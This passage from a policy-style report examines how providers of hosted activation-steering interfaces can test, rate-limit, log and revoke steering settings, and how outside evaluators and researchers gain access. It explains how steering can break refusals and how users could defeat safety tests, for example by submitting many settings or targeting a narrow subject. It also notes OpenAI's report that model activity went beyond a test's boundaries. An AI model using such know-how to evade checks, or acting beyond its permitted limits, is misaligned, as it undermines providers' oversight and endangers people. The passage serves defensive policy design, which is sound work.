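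Limiting repeated attempts reduces the user's chance of success more than a modest improvement in the classifiers would. Suppose the provider closes an account after the classifiers catch three harmful answers. The chance that they catch the first three is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the user's chance of getting at least one through before the account is closed falls from 92% to 14%. The 14% doesn't depend on how often steering works, because refused attempts produce no harmful answer to catch or miss.

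Closing accounts automatically would also punish harmless customers. Even if the classifiers wrongly flag only 0.05% of requests, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests would be flagged about five times and lose their account. The provider therefore has to look at who sent the flagged requests and what they are trying to do.

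## What do vetting, testing and monitoring add?

Every edit to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can test a steering setting (a particular edit at a particular strength) before anyone uses it. The provider can also choose who gets access, record what each setting produces, limit how many new settings a user tries, and cut off users who misuse them.

### How much a clean test proves

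Suppose a provider tests a setting on 100 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The setting may still break some refusals that the test happened to miss. If it breaks a share p of refusals and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

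For 100 trials, the bound is about 3%. If the true failure rate were higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of showing at least one failure. The table shows how the bound falls with more trials, and what they cost at half a cent per answer.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Cost per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $0.50 |
| 300 | 1% | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $5 |
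| 3,000 | 0.1% | $15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $150 |

A provider can easily afford 3,000 trials for one setting, but testing 1,000 new settings a day this way would cost $15,000 daily. Even a rate of 0.1% leaves some risk from users who keep trying.

Judge errors raise the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. If the automatic judge misses one harmful answer in five, a test of 100 requests in which it flags none rules out only rates above about 3.7%.

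The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets general expectations for tests like these on general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signs of a sound evaluation include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated runs under different conditions. Companies that sign the Code also agree to match, in their tests, the methods that people misusing the model could use. A signatory that offered steering to the public would therefore probably have to include steering in its own safety tests.

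### Why the real risk can exceed the bound

The bound applies to the average request in the test, but users choose their own requests. Suppose a setting breaks every refusal on one narrow subject and has no effect on others, and that subject makes up 1% of the requests a provider might test. A random sample of 100 requests has about a 37% chance of including none on that subject. The setting would then pass the test, and a user who asked about that subject would never be refused.

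Harmful features behave somewhat like this, because their effects often don't carry over from one category of harm to another. To get a bound of 0.1% for each of ten categories, the provider would need 3,000 clean trials in each, or 30,000 in total. Those trials could still miss a subject within one of the categories.

Sending the same requests repeatedly is a poor substitute for writing new ones. If a test includes m answers to each request, and answers to the same request have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction gives the number of independent trials that the test is worth:

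effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a provider collects 3,000 answers by sending 100 requests 30 times each, and ρ is 0.5. The test is equivalent to about 194 independent trials (3,000 / 15.5), so the upper bound is about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

A user can also defeat the test by submitting many settings. A setting that breaks 5% of refusals has a 0.6% chance of passing a test of 100 requests, so if a user submits 1,000 such settings, about six will pass by luck. The provider can reduce this problem by using new requests to retest the settings that pass and limiting how many settings each user can submit.

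### Rate limits, logs and revocation

A limit on new steering settings does more to prevent someone from searching for a harmful one than a limit on requests. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot may send a million requests with one setting, while someone looking for a harmful setting may need to try hundreds. At ten new settings a day, trying 1,000 would take 100 days. With 50 accounts it would take two days, so the limit works only if the provider can tell when accounts belong to the same person.

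A provider can find problems that the first test missed by logging each setting with its requests and answers. Suppose text classifiers normally flag one answer in 2,000, but have flagged 20 of the 2,000 answers produced with one setting. The provider can suspend that setting and test it more thoroughly. The high rate may have an innocent explanation, for example that most of the setting's users are toxicologists.

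Logs also let the provider check past requests when researchers discover a new direction that affects refusal. The provider can calculate how much of that direction each logged edit contained, then review the answers from the edits that contained the most.

However, this kind of monitoring usually finds misuse after the user has received the answer, and it misses subjects that the classifiers don't cover.

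Revoking access limits later harm, and Anthropic reserved the right to revoke access to its steering interface at any time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators' credentials expire automatically and that developers keep checking who still has access. Otherwise, an attacker could use a stolen old password or an account that should have closed when a project ended.

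### How fine-tuning services compare

Customers can already change some hosted models through commercial fine-tuning services. A customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version without receiving its weights.

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) describes how providers commonly screen uploaded fine-tuning examples to reject malicious ones, then monitor conversations with the tuned model by filtering its inputs and outputs. It argues that both checks have fundamental limits because they judge each example or conversation separately. A catalogue of steering features has a similar weakness, since individually harmless features can be harmful when combined.

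Screening the training data can also miss accidental damage. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning several models on insecure code made them more likely to answer harmful requests on other subjects. The provider therefore needs to screen the data and test the tuned model as a whole.

That whole-model test is easier to arrange for fine-tuning than for steering. Training takes time and produces a fixed model, which the provider can test once before releasing it to the customer. A steering user can change the edit with every request and get an answer immediately. A reviewer can also read fine-tuning examples, which are text, while an uploaded vector is a list of thousands of numbers. However, the provider can filter or limit a steering edit mathematically, and a steering vector is much less likely than fine-tuning to teach a model new knowledge or skills.

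A provider could make steering more like fine-tuning by requiring users to register each setting. The provider would test the setting, approve it and then serve exactly that version. This would suit a company that plans to use one tone of voice for months, because a $15 test and a short wait would hardly matter. It would suit researchers less well, because someone who wants to compare 500 settings in an afternoon would need $7,500 of tests.

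The provider could let those researchers try any edit, but only on a fixed set of harmless prompts. This would be enough for many studies of tone, bias or factual accuracy. The edited model could still produce something harmful, but the researchers couldn't ask it for help with a crime of their choice.

### Evaluators who already have models that don't refuse

Vetting lets a provider give a few people much more freedom. Some of them already receive models that rarely refuse, so letting them use steering would add little risk of misuse. Developers sometimes supply these "helpful-only" versions so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

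The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

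Suppose steering raises a normal model's harmful compliance rate from 2% to 50%, but a helpful-only model's only from 96% to 98%. A provider that trusts someone with the helpful-only model therefore gains little by blocking that person from steering its refusal features.

Common rankings of access can obscure this point. Charnock and colleagues classify helpful-only models as black-box access, the lowest of their three levels, and editing a model's internal state as white-box access, the highest. These levels reflect how deeply an evaluator can inspect or change the model, not how much harm someone could do with its answers.

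Hurel and colleagues rank the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Their ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts in a Google-supported project. But they group activation edits with changes to weights and safety controls, and many of their examples for this category, such as hidden backdoors, involve lasting changes that could affect later users. Steering ends with the request, so it probably poses less danger to later users, though their high rating for bypassing safeguards seems justified for a normal model.

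#### What vetting can't prevent

Charnock and colleagues note that a vetted evaluator may still misuse a less restricted model. Honest evaluators can also have accidents. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond a test's intended boundaries. It attributed the incidents to a combination of the test setups and the models' growing capabilities.

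Vetting is weakest when the approved person receives a copy of the weights. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A hosted steering interface avoids that risk because the provider keeps the weights and can close an account.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) warns that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could work out its approximate weights. It also notes that researchers can learn from changing part of a model without seeing the original values. A provider could therefore accept edits and return only text, although this would prevent experiments that depend on reading activations.

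#### What the EU Code and recent agreements provide

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* says evaluation teams should receive, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The developer must consider the security risks of this access and take suitable precautions. The Code doesn't specifically mention editing activations, so a developer could argue that letting evaluators read them is enough.

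The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A signatory can also skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, which is very little time to explore thousands of features.

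The Code also bars developers from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission, because doing so could compromise the evaluation. But Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review sessions. The developer and evaluator could settle this in their contract, for example by letting the developer keep records but open them only after a suspected incident.

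Agreements from late 2026 give some evaluators broader access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools in its offices. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which specializes in studying and editing models' internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Such arrangements remain rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "highly limited" and dependent on each developer's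 discretion.

### Researchers outside the approved group

Vetting can exclude people who would do valuable work. The Code's requirements for independent evaluators include significant expertise, experience with model evaluations and suitable information security. A specialist organization can meet these more easily than a graduate student with an unusual idea. The company that decides who qualifies may also have reasons to exclude its harshest critics.

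Lack of access to models was already affecting research in 2023. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers, and seven, all academics, said access could determine whether a project went ahead. Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 AI safety papers. Company researchers had internal access to the models they studied in 26 of 37 papers, compared with 1 of 18 for academics. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on a company's API. The sample is small and the figures are old, but most interpretability research still can't be done through an API that accepts only text.

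Terms of use that forbid bypassing a model's safety training also forbid well-meaning researchers from testing whether steering can do it. A researcher who finds a serious flaw might keep quiet for fear of losing access or facing legal action. One remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research. Hurel and colleagues recommend including one in contracts, along with a duty to tell the developer quickly about dangerous discoveries.

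#### Minimally sufficient access

Bucknall and Trager propose giving each research project the least access it needs, an approach they call "minimally sufficient access". More trusted researchers could receive more sensitive controls, while a larger group would get basic ones. A board independent of the company's own research could weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each request. They also suggest that an outside organization could manage access for several companies.

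For steering, this would let a provider match the controls to the experiment. A researcher studying politeness might need only a few approved directions at mild strengths, while one studying refusal would need access to refusal features but might not need to read the harmful answers. The provider could run the refusal experiment on its own servers, score the answers and return only the share of requests the model refused.

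That arrangement would keep harmful text away from the researcher, but the score could still help someone find an edit that disables refusal. The provider would have to prevent that person from using the same edit through an ordinary account. The researcher would also have to trust the provider's judge, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to check the provider's claims. An independent evaluator with access to a sample of the answers could check the scores for the researcher.

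Bucknall and Trager excluded reading and editing activations from the research API they recommended in 2023 because they considered these controls too sensitive and the methods that used them too immature. The concern about immaturity is weaker now that researchers have used steering to study refusal, bias and models' awareness of being tested. The concern about sensitivity still applies, especially to reading activations.

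Their proposal also leaves some difficult decisions to whoever runs the system. They acknowledge that someone must define what counts as research and set fair criteria for each level of access. An independent board would reduce the company's influence over those decisions, but it could be slow, and small research groups might still struggle to meet its security requirements. Publishing the criteria and giving reasons for each rejection would at least let outsiders see whom the system excludes.
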